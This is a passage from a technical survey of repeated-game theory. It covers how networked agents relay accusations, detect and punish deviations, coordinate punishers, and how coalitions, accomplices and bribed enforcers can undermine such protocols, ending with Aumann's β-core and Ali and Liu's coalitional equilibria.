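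For accusations the count is slightly different, because the punisher can ignore any copy that has passed through the accused. If the accused is guilty, at most k − 1 accomplices remain to suppress the report. If the accused is innocent, up to k colluders may have forged it. The punisher should therefore wait for k + 1 copies, and it needs 2k separate routes that avoid the accused to be sure of getting them. With signatures, k routes are enough. Both figures follow from Dolev's way of counting. They ensure only that the report comes from the witness it names, and adding routes does not help the punisher detect whether that witness is lying.

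### A folk theorem for agents who talk only to neighbours

Benso combines the problems of witnesses and relays. In Benso's model, agents in a fixed network see exactly what their neighbours do and can send messages only to neighbours, though they can send the same message to several at once. Payoffs may depend on what everybody does. Benso proves that the folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected when any one agent is removed. The condition is necessary, as Renault and Tomala had already proved in 1998, because otherwise a single agent could control everything that one part of the network learns about another.

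To prove the other half, Benso uses random numbers to expose liars:

- In every round, each agent sends its neighbours a fresh random number along with its message. Only they know this number, which serves as a key.
- After a breach, the culprit's neighbours repeat its name and the date of the breach round after round, and those who come to believe the accusation repeat it in turn.
- If a neighbour of agent j catches j lying, it sends j's key for that round the other way around the network. An agent that isn't a neighbour of j cannot guess the key, so it cannot discredit j.
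- An agent believes an accusation if one neighbour has repeated it often enough and no matching key has arrived from another direction.

The method is slow. If the longest cycle in the network has c agents, the protocol runs for c − 3 blocks of 2c − 3 rounds, and at least one more agent learns the truth in each block. Everyone knows the culprit after 1 + (c − 3)(2c − 3) rounds, and punishment starts in the next round. That is round 16 in a circle of five and round 121 in a circle of ten. In the exchange example with β = 4 and δ = 0.9, even permanent exclusion deters a breach only if it starts within 32 rounds, so a delay like Benso's would be short enough only if the longest cycle had six agents or fewer. The theorem holds for any delay because δ can be as close to 1 as necessary.

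Benso assumes that at most one agent deviates in each round, though it may be a different agent each time. A majority vote over three routes can then fail, as Laclau, Renou and Venel (2020) explain in *Robust communication on networks*, whose protocol resembles Benso's. Suppose a message naming agent i travels by three routes with two relays each. A relay on the first route changes the name to x, and one round later a relay on the second route changes it to y. The receiver gets x, y and i, and cannot tell this from a case where the true name was x and relays on the other two routes changed it. Laclau and colleagues prove that two separate routes are enough if relays can address groups, but their protocol takes 28 rounds and more than a hundred meetings in this example.

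Two colluders acting in the same round defeat Benso's protocol. If j spreads a false accusation and the neighbour who should send out j's key is an accomplice, the key never arrives and the accusation stands. Benso conjectures that the main ideas extend to k deviations in every round if the network is 2k-connected. Every agent in such a network has at least 2k neighbours, and 2k is the number of witnesses needed against k colluders.

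Results from computer science don't settle the conjecture. *Partition Detection in Byzantine Networks* (2024) reports that when a faulty agent has to send all its neighbours the same message, connectivity only has to exceed 3f/2, rounded down. For f = 4, that means 7 instead of the 8 that Benso's formula would give. But this result is for networks where the same agents are faulty throughout. When the faulty agents can change from round to round, *Agreement Protocols on an Arbitrary Network* (2017) shows that connectivity above 4f is sufficient, or 17 for f = 4.

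The conjecture concerns how many agents deviate at once, whatever their reasons. To deal with coalitions, one also has to decide which joint plans count as profitable and whether the members share what they know, and Benso leaves both questions open. A proof of the conjecture would show that the agents in the network learn who deviated despite k liars, but to cover coalitions it would also have to rule out plans that benefit the coalition as a whole even though the others punish one of its members.

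### Relays that lie only when it pays

In Dolev's model, faulty relays may do anything, even harm themselves, and honest relays follow the protocol whatever their interests. Self-interested relays won't lie if it hurts them, so fewer routes may be enough. But they also won't pass on a true report if it hurts them, and no number of routes helps if every relay prefers to keep quiet. The thresholds for faulty relays are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-interested ones.

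*Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries* (Fujita, Koshiba and Yasunaga, 2020) shows that secure transmission can tolerate more corrupted channels when the adversary fears detection. A sender and a receiver are connected by several channels, some of which an adversary controls. Against an adversary who will do anything, perfectly secure transmission is possible only if the adversary controls fewer than half the channels. The paper considers an adversary who would like to read or corrupt the message but cares more about not being caught. The sender splits the message into shares so that the receiver is very likely to notice a forged one. The adversary then prefers to leave the shares alone, and the message gets through even if only one channel is honest. With ten channels, the sender can cope with nine corrupted ones instead of four.

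If the adversary dislikes detection but might still accept it to do damage, this works only when the sender and receiver also have a public channel that nobody can tamper with. Without one, an adversary who controls half the channels can again prevent perfect security.

Fujita and colleagues even allow adversaries to control every channel, as long as there are at least two adversaries and each wants the others caught. If the adversaries cooperate, no security is possible. Accomplices do cooperate, so a protocol for coalitions can rely on their fear of detection but not on their rivalry. In a network of exchanges, they have reason to fear being caught in a lie only if the other agents can agree on who lied and punish that agent.

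### Telling deviators apart when the evidence is noisy

So far, we have assumed that witnesses know for certain that a breach happened. Often they see only a signal that is more likely after a breach, such as a late delivery that could also be an accident. For punishment to work, any profitable deviation must then change the probabilities of what observers see, or nobody would notice it. To punish only the culprit, observers also need different agents' deviations to change these probabilities in different ways, a condition called pairwise identifiability. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used such conditions in 1994 to prove a folk theorem for agents who all see the same noisy signal.

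These conditions compare lone deviators with each other, and agents who deviate jointly can get around them. Suppose everyone sees a light that is red, green or blue in each round, with the following probabilities.

| Who cheats | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Agent 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Agent 2 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Agent 3 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 30% | 30% | 40% |

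Given enough rounds, observers can tell which agent cheated if only one did. But if agents 1 and 2 cheat together, their effects on the light add up to exactly the effect of agent 3 cheating alone, so they frame agent 3 without saying anything.

A joint deviation can also go undetected. Suppose two agents should each send a parcel, and the public learns only whether the number of parcels sent was even or odd. If one agent cheats, the number is odd and everyone knows someone cheated. If both cheat, the number is zero, which is even, just as it would be if both had complied. To identify deviating coalitions, a designer would have to compare the effects of every possible joint deviation with those of every deviation by other agents.

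In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) use statistical tests to trigger punishment. Their agents agree to randomise, for instance to cooperate with a certain probability in each round. The agents see each other's actions but not the probabilities used, so they keep testing whether each agent's record fits the agreement. If a test rejects this for any agent, all of them switch permanently to a stage-game equilibrium that serves as punishment.

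One version of the scheme tests after every round. It keeps the chance of ever punishing honest agents below a chosen level γ and detects any substantial deviation within a finite expected time. But it covers only cheats who use the same wrong probabilities in every round, and it yields only an approximate Nash equilibrium. The other version tests fixed-length blocks of rounds. It covers all deviations by a single agent and makes the threats approximately credible except after unlikely histories, but it gives no overall guarantee against false alarms.

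Slow tests require patient agents. For the first version, Capitaine and colleagues' condition is

δ^τ ≥ (b − (1 − γ)v)/(b − u),

where τ is the longest expected time to detection, b an agent's best possible payoff, v its payoff under the agreement and u its payoff during punishment, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from γ and τ, this is the condition for a grim trigger. If b is 1, v is 0.8, u is 0.2 and γ is 5%, the right-hand side is 0.3. Detection may then take 11 rounds on average if δ is 0.9, and 119 if δ is 0.99.

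Both versions are designed for lone deviators. They test agents one by one, so a pair can pass every test while breaking the agreement. Suppose two suppliers should each deliver on a random half of all days, independently, so that their customer receives something on three days out of four. If they instead share a van and always come on the same random days, they save on transport and each supplier's record still looks like a series of fair coin tosses, but the customer receives something on only half of all days.

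A test of their joint record would expose them, because both would deliver on the same day half the time instead of a quarter. But with 100 agents, testing every pair as well as every agent takes 5,050 tests instead of 100. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the designer would have to lower the risk allowed for each test from 0.05% to about 0.001%. Each test would then need more evidence, so the agents would have to be more patient.

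### Limits on noisy monitoring in large groups

Even lone deviators are hard to deter when many agents share a limited signal. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies groups of N agents whose actions are subject to independent accidents. It measures public information by channel capacity C, the most the signal can reveal in one round about the outcomes of all the agents' actions. A signal with two possible values has a capacity of at most log 2, or about 0.69, however large the group.

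Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation breaks down if (1 − δ)N/C is large. More precisely, in any Nash equilibrium, the average amount that agents could gain by cheating in a single round is at most a constant times

√(δC/((1 − δ)N)).

The constant depends on the range of payoffs and the amount of noise. When this bound is small, agents can sustain only behaviour that is already close to their short-term interest. For example, suppose a public signal has two values, δ is 0.99, and each agent chooses between two actions and takes the unintended one a quarter of the time. The bound then falls to a tenth of the payoff range once the group has about 55,000 members. Smaller groups may also fail to cooperate, but this theorem doesn't show it.

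Information about individuals works much better. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if random audits publicly reveal each agent's outcome with some fixed probability, cooperation is possible when (1 − δ) log N is small enough. When a group grows from 100 to 10,000, 1 − δ has to fall to roughly half its value, whereas with a single two-valued signal it has to fall to about a hundredth. If a noisy group relies on punishing everyone together, 1/(1 − δ) has to grow almost exponentially with N, because one agent's conduct hardly ever decides whether the group gets punished. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which has more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each member's sales and penalises individual offenders instead of starting a price war.

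These theorems, too, consider only individual deviations. The negative results also apply to coalitions, because an agreement that withstands coalitions of up to k agents must also withstand each agent alone. The positive result does not automatically apply, since two audited agents might still gain by doing each other favours that the agreement forbids. Colluders cannot frame an honest agent through their own actions, however, because each agent's audit depends only on that agent's conduct. If the agents carry out the audits themselves, colluding auditors can still frame an honest agent.

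## Coordinating punishers so that penalties are carried out and stay bounded

Even when a true report reaches several honest agents who will meet the culprit, each has to decide whether to punish, and the right choice depends on what the others do. If each leaves the punishment to someone else, the culprit goes unpunished. If they all punish, the culprit may face so many punishments that another breach would leave it no worse off.

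Repeated punishment is harmless when exchanges are valuable. But Vilaça and Rodrigues also study "general exchanges", where the protocol must work for every β above 1 + α, the cost of sending and receiving. Agents here can no longer scale or refuse a punishment. They can send the value, send nothing, or punish by sending garbage of the same size.

An agent that receives garbage has still sent its own value, so it loses 1 + α in the meeting. It accepts this loss only because refusing would count as a new breach and bring a further punishment. Once it expects garbage at every meeting for as long as punishments can last, a further punishment would add nothing, and it does better to cheat everyone. Although Vilaça and Rodrigues do not discuss this, a victim who will soon meet the culprit again may also prefer not to report a breach if one more accusation would lead the culprit to cheat everyone.

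### Why punishers should not simply withhold

In a grim trigger, both sides stop sending after a breach, so the punisher loses nothing by punishing. In a changing network, though, the culprit may not know whether its next neighbour has heard of the breach. Suppose agent 1 has cheated agent 2 and now meets agent 4. If agent 4 has heard, both should send nothing. If it hasn't, it expects a value and will treat silence as a new breach. Agent 1 may be unable to tell these cases apart because it doesn't know which graph it is on. On some graphs, agent 1 is also the only link between the agents who know of the first breach and those who don't, so it can show each side a different history. Vilaça and Rodrigues prove that a protocol cannot enforce accountability if it requires agents to withhold values in such meetings.

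Withholding can also discourage reporting. Suppose agent 3 is due to withhold from agent 1, but agent 2 has just cheated it and it can report this only through agent 1. If agent 3 withholds, its report reaches no one, so agent 2 could cheat it without being punished. If the protocol instead requires agent 3 to send whenever it has such a report, agent 3 gains from the lenient evasive strategy described earlier, which hides the breach.

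Vilaça also rules out punishing the culprit by demanding ever larger messages from it. If the culprit refuses each demand, the demands soon exceed its upload capacity, and after that nobody can increase its punishment.

Vilaça and Rodrigues therefore focus on protocols that are "safe", meaning that agents always send either a value or garbage, and "bounded", meaning that all punishments end within a fixed time after agents stop deviating.

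### When two punishers cannot coordinate

Three agents meet as follows, and each knows only its own neighbours.

| | Graph G₁ | Graph G₂ | Graph G₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1** | 1 with 2 | 1 with 2 | 1 with 2 |
| **Round 2** | 2 with 3 | 2 with 3 | 2 with 3 |
| **Round 3** | 1 with 2 | 1 with 3 | 1 with 2, 1 with 3 |

Agent 1 cheats agent 2 in round 1, and any punishment has to come by round 3. When β is barely above 1, punishment outweighs the 1 that agent 1 saved only if it is certain to happen. Agent 2 must therefore punish on G₁, and agent 3 must punish on G₂. But agent 2 cannot tell G₃ from G₁, and agent 3 cannot tell G₃ from G₂, so both punish on G₃ and agent 1 is punished twice for one breach.

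A designer who knew that β was 4 could avoid this by having each of them punish with probability 1/2. Agent 1 would then expect to lose 2 on G₁ or G₂, before discounting, and would expect one punishment on G₃. The difficulty arises because the protocol must also work when β is close to the cost of an exchange.

Eventual distinguishability limits how often such situations may occur. For an agent i, a graph G and a deadline ρ, let Φ(G, m) be the set of i's punishment opportunities before round m + ρ for meetings in round m or later. Suppose i has k neighbours in round m. That round is *indistinguishable* for i on G if G\* contains two graphs G₁ and G₂ such that:

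- every agent with an opportunity in Φ(G₁, m) has the same information about the network on G₁ as on G when that opportunity comes, and the same holds for G₂;
- Φ(G₁, m) and Φ(G₂, m) have fewer than k opportunities in common;
- together, Φ(G₁, m) and Φ(G₂, m) contain exactly the opportunities in Φ(G, m).

The network satisfies **eventual distinguishability** if, for some deadline ρ and some round m\*, no round after m\* is indistinguishable for any agent on any permitted graph. The proof of necessity also requires agent i to have k neighbours in round m on both G₁ and G₂, a condition missing from the definition.

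In the example, k is 1. One set contains only agent 2's opportunity on G₁, and the other contains only agent 3's opportunity on G₂. The two sets have no opportunity in common, so round 1 is indistinguishable for agent 1 on G₃.

The proof considers an agent that cheats all k of its neighbours in every round. Because β may be close to 1, each round of cheating must add at least k expected punishments. In an indistinguishable round, the possible punishers on G₁ must supply k of these, and so must those on G₂. Each group behaves on G as it does on its own graph, and at most k − 1 punishments count towards both totals, so the agent faces at least 2k − (k − 1) = k + 1 on G. Its k neighbours can carry out at most k punishments per round, so the backlog of punishments not yet carried out never shrinks and grows by at least one in each indistinguishable round.

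If such rounds keep recurring, the backlog grows without limit. But the agent has at most (n − 1)(ρ − 1) meetings in the next ρ − 1 rounds, so the punishments cannot all end on time, and no safe and bounded protocol can enforce accountability in general exchanges. A finite number of indistinguishable rounds does no harm, so the condition applies only from some round onwards. Vilaça and Rodrigues prove a similar result for safe protocols without a fixed limit on the length of punishments. For these protocols, indistinguishable rounds may recur forever, but only if the intervals between them are unbounded.

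Repeating the three-agent example gives a network that violates the condition. The meetings of G₃ repeat forever, with longer and longer gaps in which nobody meets, and the adversary can end any repetition as in G₁ or G₂ instead. The gaps eventually exceed any ρ, and from then on the first round of every repetition is indistinguishable. This network also violates timely punishments, since agent 1 can cheat safely just before a long gap.

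Without the gaps, a slightly later deadline solves the problem. Agent 1 meets agent 2 again in round 4 whatever happened in round 3, so the agents can leave the punishment to agent 2.

The same reasoning suggests that timely punishments imply eventual distinguishability as defined, although Vilaça and Rodrigues do not say this. Under timely punishments, an agent who has met someone keeps meeting others, and because there are finitely many agents, it must meet some of them repeatedly. At a later meeting, those agents could already have learned from the agent itself whom it met in between, so no round is indistinguishable for a large enough ρ. If the implication holds, the second condition matters mainly for protocols with a given deadline. However, the definition is generous because it counts information that only the culprit could have passed on, and a culprit may lie.

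### A protocol that counts the punishments owed

Vilaça and Rodrigues give a protocol for general exchanges that works in well-connected networks. Each agent must know how many neighbours each of its neighbours has before it sends anything. Every round's graph must also stay connected if any one agent drops out, so news about an agent reaches all the others within n rounds without passing through that agent.

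Agents keep two kinds of record for the last n rounds:

- **Reports** state which agents met and whether either of them failed to send. Each agent files a report on every neighbour it meets.
- **Tallies** state how many punishments each agent owes.

Every message contains all of these records. An agent copies reports it does not yet have and adopts the highest tally it receives, but ignores what a neighbour passes on about itself.

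Suppose an agent enters round t owing xₜ punishments, has dₜ neighbours and cheats yₜ of them. Each neighbour punishes it with probability min(1, xₜ/dₜ), so the expected number of punishments is xₜ or dₜ, whichever is smaller. The agent's tally for round t + n is

xₜ₊ₙ = max(0, xₜ − dₜ) + yₜ.

The wait of n rounds gives all possible punishers time to receive the same reports. Because they know the degree, they can share the punishments without agreeing on who acts. The formula comes from Vilaça's thesis. In the earlier paper, an agent who cheats even one neighbour incurs dₜ new punishments instead of yₜ.

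In a network of five agents, the count might run as follows for an agent who cheats three neighbours in round 1 and then behaves well.

| Round | Neighbours | Punishments owed | Chance that each neighbour punishes | Neighbours cheated | Owed five rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The agent expects three punishments for its three breaches. These can take time, because an agent with few neighbours works off its tally slowly. Vilaça proves that they are carried out within n² rounds, so the protocol is an equilibrium if βδ^(n²) is at least 1, taking the total cost of an exchange as 1. With β at 4, this condition requires δ to be at least about 0.95 for five agents and 0.986 for ten. With β at 1.25, the minimum for ten agents rises to about 0.998.

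If agents have to ask their neighbours for their degrees, a culprit has a reason to exaggerate its own. An agent who is due to be punished once and has two neighbours can cut each neighbour's chance of punishing it from 1/2 to 1/9 by claiming to have nine. In Vilaça's remedy, agents exchange encrypted values first, then degrees, and finally the keys. They also include the claimed degrees in their reports, so a liar faces punishment later.

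### What an accomplice can do to the records

In the three-agent example, suppose a fourth agent knows whom agent 1 will meet in round 3, and tells agents 2 and 3 beforehand which of them should punish. If agent 4 is agent 1's accomplice, it can tell each of them that the other will punish. Then neither does, although both are honest, know of the breach and meet agent 1. If agent 4 instead wants to hurt agent 1, it can tell both to punish.

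In general exchanges, an accusation must reach an honest punisher, and honest punishers must also receive consistent information about one another. If agent 4 has to sign its instructions, and agents 2 and 3 can compare them before round 3 without going through agent 4, they will see that the instructions contradict each other. They can then fall back on a fixed rule, such as having the lower-numbered agent punish. The two signed instructions also prove to everyone else that agent 4 lied.

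The protocol with tallies does not rely on a single coordinator, but an accomplice can still corrupt the count. The following attacks are inferences from its rules. Suppose that in a network of five agents, agent 1 enters round 1 owing three punishments and meets only agents 2 and 3, so it should still owe one in round 6. In round 5, the last round in which agents accept reports about round 1, agent 4 falsely tells agent 2 that it also met agent 1 in round 1. Agent 2 counts three neighbours and concludes that agent 1 owes nothing, while agent 3 counts two and concludes that agent 1 owes one punishment. If agents 2 and 3 are agent 1's only neighbours in round 6, agent 2 will not punish and agent 3 will punish with probability 1/2. If agent 4 tells both of them the same lie, neither will punish.

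A false accusation has the opposite effect. Suppose agent 1 owed nothing and cheated one neighbour in round 1. If agent 4 convinces agents 2 and 3 that agent 1 also cheated agent 4, they count two breaches and both punish agent 1 in round 6.

Signatures do not prevent either lie, but agents 2 and 3 saw in round 1 that agent 1 had exactly two neighbours. If they recorded this number and passed it on, the others could reject the invented meeting. Exposing a false accusation about a real meeting is harder and requires witnesses.

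Signatures do help against a third attack. Vilaça and Rodrigues note that if messages have a fixed size, a culprit can flood the network with false reports until others discard the true ones. If every report needs its issuer's signature, agents can limit how many they accept from each issuer. But each accomplice can still send reports up to its own limit, so a designer would have to leave more room in messages for larger coalitions.

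Better records do not solve the problem of pardons. The tally falls by one for each neighbour the culprit meets, because it assumes that all neighbours punish with the prescribed probability. Suppose ten agents all meet in every round, and agent 1 cheats one outsider. Ten rounds later, each of its nine neighbours should punish it with probability 1/9. If one of them, agent 4, is an accomplice and never does, the expected number of punishments falls to 8/9. If receiving has no cost and each punishment with garbage costs agent 1 one value, β, the pair saves 1 and loses at most 8β/9. The pair therefore gains whenever β is below 1.125, however patient the agents are. Agents 1 and 4 meet in every round, so they can share the gain through small favours even without money.

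In this network, no accomplice can stop any report from reaching anyone. Vilaça's version of the protocol can therefore fail against pairs of colluding agents even when coalition members cannot interfere with reports, so the conjecture about collusion is false for this protocol.

The harsher rule in the 2016 paper does better here, because if agent 1 cheats all eight outsiders, it saves 8 and still faces eight punishments from them. But that rule fails when the neighbours change. Suppose agent 1 cheats three outsiders in one round, and n rounds later meets two outsiders and its accomplice. It then faces two punishments for three breaches, and the pair gains whenever β is below 1.5. A designer could add extra punishments to make up for pardons, but an agent with no accomplices would then face more than one punishment per breach, and its backlog could again become too long. Whether some other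 protocol for general exchanges withstands deviations by pairs is an open question.

### Leaving punishment to specialists

Sending garbage leaves a punisher no worse off than sending the value, so agents in these protocols have no reason to refuse. But many real punishments leave whoever imposes them worse off. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) compares two ways of organising punishment in that case. Under community enforcement, everyone stops cooperating after a breach. Under specialised enforcement, some members produce nothing and instead punish those who fail to cooperate.

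In their basic model, everybody sees everything. Each producer chooses a level of cooperation x, which costs it x and gives every other member f(x). An enforcer can spend effort y to inflict a loss of g(y) on a producer. With k + 1 producers and no enforcer, the highest level that the threat of a general breakdown can sustain satisfies

x = δk·f(x).

If one member becomes an enforcer, the highest levels of cooperation and punishment under pure specialised enforcement satisfy

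x = g(y) and y = δ/(1 − δ) · k·f(x).

In the first equation, the amount a producer saves by cheating equals its loss from being punished. In the second, the enforcer's effort equals the value of all the cooperation it would lose by not punishing. The enforcer punishes a culprit once, and everyone then cooperates as before. If the enforcer fails to punish, all producers permanently stop cooperating.

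For example, suppose a group has five members, δ = 0.1 and f(x) = 2√x, and each unit of the enforcer's effort reduces the culprit's payoff by 4. If all five are producers, they can sustain a cooperation level of only 0.64. If one is an enforcer instead, the other four can sustain about 12.6, and the enforcer must be ready to exert about 3.2 units of effort on a punishment.

If producers also punish the culprit by withdrawing cooperation, the enforcer will punish less, because it benefits from everyone's cooperation and now has less to gain from doing its job. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that pure specialised enforcement sustains the most cooperation if an extra unit of enforcer effort always lowers the culprit's payoff by at least one unit. If enforcers are less effective, the best arrangement also has the other producers cut back their cooperation for one round while the culprit keeps cooperating.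 Spreading an enforcer's punishment over several rounds does not help, because a producer who still has punishments coming is less willing to cooperate in the meantime.

These results can change when agents see different things. Acemoglu and Wolitzky construct an example with four producers and two enforcers in which a producer who cheats three times in a row can face both the enforcer's punishment and the loss of another producer's cooperation. The enforcer still punishes because it does not know that cooperation is about to end. The combined penalty raises the sustainable level of cooperation very slightly, from 493.827 to 493.830, provided nobody tells the enforcer.

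### When the specialist joins the coalition

Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave out simultaneous deviations, as is standard in such models. The analysis below applies their equations to a coalition, which goes beyond their results.

At the highest sustainable level of cooperation, the enforcer is indifferent between punishing and not punishing, so after a breach even a tiny bribe is enough to stop the enforcer from punishing. In the example, the culprit would lose 12.6 if punished, but otherwise only its share of future cooperation, worth about 1.0 to it today.

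The pair can also profit from planning the breach in advance. By contributing nothing, the producer saves 12.6, but the enforcer loses the 7.1 it would have received from that producer's cooperation. The resulting breakdown reduces the producer's payoff by 1.0 and the enforcer's by 3.2. The pair still gains about 1.4 in total, so a bribe can leave both better off. The plan is no longer profitable if the agreed cooperation level is about 10.2 or less, so preventing it means accepting less cooperation.

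A general breakdown of cooperation also hurts the innocent. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, one advantage of specialised enforcement is that a single mistake does not trigger such a breakdown, because a producer and an enforcer both have to fail. But a corrupt producer and enforcer can both fail on purpose.

Enforcers can instead discipline one another. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest a hierarchy in which each level punishes the one below and the community punishes only the top level. If a culprit recruits k − 1 enforcers, a chain of k levels still contains one outside the coalition. To deter the coalition, that enforcer must learn of the failure below it and impose a penalty larger than the coalition's total gain. It may also have been willing to punish only because it feared a superior who now belongs to the coalition.

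*Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (2019) models corruption among punishers who are not part of a fixed coalition. Defectors offer a bribe with probability q and punishers accept it with probability p, which reduces the expected fine from each punisher from B to (1 − pq)B. The expected fine falls by a quarter if both probabilities are one half, and falls to zero between committed accomplices, for whom both probabilities are 1.

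Repeated dealings make such bribes easier to enforce. *Cryptoeconomic Security for Data Availability Committees* (2022) considers an adversary who bribes committee members to withhold data they are supposed to supply. Either side could break the deal, but the adversary can offer a bribe before each round and permanently stop paying any member who supplies the data. This grim trigger strategy, which can also sustain honest cooperation, sustains the bribery if the parties are patient enough.

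A permanent enforcer is well placed to form such a relationship, so rotating enforcers helps. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of large groups, producers choose how much to cooperate before they learn which enforcer will monitor them. If there are ten enforcers, one per group, and one is an accomplice, a cheating producer has only a one-in-ten chance of being monitored by the accomplice. Making the punishment one ninth harsher restores the expected penalty, provided the other nine enforcers are willing to carry it out.

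## Deterring coalitions in repeated play when everything is observed

Blocked reports, false accusations and private pardons all work because agents do not see everything. Suppose instead that every agent sees everyone's actions at the end of each round. Members of a coalition may still gain together from a deviation that none of them would try alone, and they may still agree to skip a punishment that hurts all of them.

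### Aumann's theorem and the β-core

Robert Aumann, who introduced strong equilibrium in 1959, also worked out which payoffs the strong equilibria of a repeated game can yield. As Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, restates the result, they are the payoffs at which outsiders can stop the members of any coalition from all getting more. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, shows that these payoffs form a set called the β-core. (This β is only a label and has nothing to do with the value β of an exchange.)

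A coalition is "β-effective" for a list of payoffs, one per member, if it can respond to any strategy the outsiders choose with a joint strategy that gives each member at least the listed payoff. Payoffs for all agents are in the β-core if the agents can achieve them together and no coalition is β-effective for payoffs that would make every member better off.

The coalition knows the outsiders' strategy when it replies. Aumann contrasts this with α-effectiveness, where the coalition must find one plan that works against everything the outsiders might do. Suppose two partners jointly pick one of two options, and an outsider picks one too. If the picks match, one partner wins 1 and the other loses 1, with the option determining who wins. If the picks differ, both partners get 0. Partners who know the outsider's strategy, even a random one, can always secure an average of 0 each, but no single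 plan guarantees this against every strategy.

In an equilibrium, it is right to assume that a coalition knows the outsiders' strategy, since its members know the agreement and therefore how others will respond to a breach. Aumann's agents care only about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. If a coalition deviates from an agreement in the β-core, the outsiders can switch permanently to a strategy that prevents the coalition's members from all doing better than under the agreement. If the agreement is outside the β-core, there is a coalition that has, for any strategy the outsiders choose, some reply that makes all its members better off, and it can use such a reply in every round.

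In the two-agent exchange with β at 4, a pair of payoffs is in the β-core if each agent gets at least 0 and the two cannot both do better. These pairs form two line segments on a graph, one from (0, 3.75) to (3, 3) and the other from (3, 3) to (3.75, 0). *Dynamical systems associated to the β-core in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2017) finds the same shape for another version of the game. The folk theorem for lone deviators also allows payoffs such as (1, 1), but the β-core excludes them because the two agents could both switch to sending in every round.

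With three agents, pairs can also deviate. Suppose all three meet in every round, and agents 1 and 2 exchange values with each other and also supply agent 3, who sends nothing. Agents 1 and 2 each get 4 − 2 = 2, and agent 3 gets 8. A patient supplier cannot gain by deviating alone, because the other two can hold it to 0. But agents 1 and 2 can secure 3 each by exchanging only with each other, whatever agent 3 does, so the agreement is outside the β-core. If all three exchange with one another, each gets 6, and no coalition can get more for all its members if outsiders stop sending to it.

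Aumann's test assumes a coalition can keep to its plan forever. In the example, agents 1 and 2 must trust each other never to go back to agent 3 on better terms. The test also does not require outsiders to be willing to carry out their punishments.

### Coalitions that cannot commit themselves

Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, drop the assumption that coalition members can commit themselves and require every threat to be credible. In their model, a plan sets a default outcome for each round based on what has happened so far. Any coalition can "block" the default and choose another outcome within its power. When each agent controls its own actions, the coalition's members change theirs while outsiders keep to the plan. Everyone then sees the outcome and who blocked.

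The plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if no coalition C, after any history, can block and choose an outcome a′ such that every member i gets

(1 − δ)vᵢ(a′) + δUᵢ′ > Uᵢ.

Here vᵢ(a′) is i's payoff in the current round, Uᵢ′ is its average payoff from the next round on after C blocks, and Uᵢ is its average payoff if nobody blocks. The averages discount later rounds, and the factor 1 − δ puts a single round's payoff on the same scale.

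Coalition members can coordinate their actions within a round, but they cannot commit to actions in later rounds. After the block, each expects the others to follow the plan, even if it requires punishing a former partner. They can block again, but only if every member of the new coalition gains.

The grim trigger in the two-agent exchange fails this test. After a breach, when both agents are supposed to withhold, they would both gain by sending to each other for one round, and no further threat can stop them because neither can get less than 0 afterwards. Ali and Liu prove more generally that punishments that treat all agents alike do not help. In a symmetric game, a plan that always prescribes the same action for everyone passes the test only if the best such outcome already withstands coalitions in a single round. Sending in both directions does not withstand them, because either agent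 would gain by withholding.

A one-sided punishment solves the problem. After agent 1 cheats, it sends for one round while agent 2 withholds, and then both resume exchange. If agent 1 refuses to send, it faces the same punishment in the next round. Agent 1 saves 1 by cheating but loses 4 in the next round, so cooperation holds if δ is at least 1/4, the same threshold as for the grim trigger. Agent 2 gets 4 during the punishment, the most it can get in any round, so agent 1 cannot persuade it to skip the punishment.

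### Punishing one member as a scapegoat

Ali and Liu's main theorem describes what patient agents can sustain. Let C(i) be the group of agents whose interests coincide completely with agent i's, including i itself. Agent i's coalitional minmax is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when everybody in C(i) joins in the best reply:

v̲ᵢ = min over defaults a of [ max over outcomes a′ that C(i) can reach from a of vᵢ(a′) ].

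If nobody else's interests coincide with agent i's, its coalitional minmax is its ordinary minmax payoff, except that the plans here do not randomise. Payoffs are strictly coalitionally rational if the agents can reach them, either with a single outcome or on average over several, and every agent gets more than its coalitional minmax.

Ali and Liu prove that no perfect coalitional equilibrium gives any agent less than its coalitional minmax, and that any given strictly coalitionally rational payoffs can be achieved in some such equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. An earlier version of the paper, *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2020), called these equilibria "stable conventions" and assumed that no two agents had completely aligned interests. Its theorem used only individual minmax payoffs. The later version drops the assumption and gives aligned agents a higher minimum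 payoff.

If no two agents' interests coincide, the theorem allows patient agents the same payoffs as the folk theorem for lone deviators. A joint deviation needs every member of the coalition, so the plan only has to give one member a reason to refuse. Ali and Liu credit Peter DeMarzo with using such a "scapegoat" in 1992, for games with a finite number of rounds.

When no two agents' interests coincide, the proof works as follows:

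1. **Choose a separate penalty for each agent.** Agent i's penalty is a set of long-run payoffs that gives i less than the agreement does. Every other agent must prefer i's penalty to its own. Such penalties exist because no two agents rank all outcomes in the same way.
2. **Name a scapegoat.** When a coalition blocks, the lowest-numbered member becomes the scapegoat. The plan then treats this agent as if it had deviated alone, and the other members have nothing to pay for.
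3. **Hold the scapegoat to its minmax payoff for L rounds.** After that, everyone moves to the scapegoat's long-run penalty and stays there unless someone blocks again.
4. **Protect the punishment.** If the scapegoat alone blocks, the L rounds start again. If a coalition that includes anyone else blocks, its lowest-numbered member other than the current scapegoat becomes the new one.

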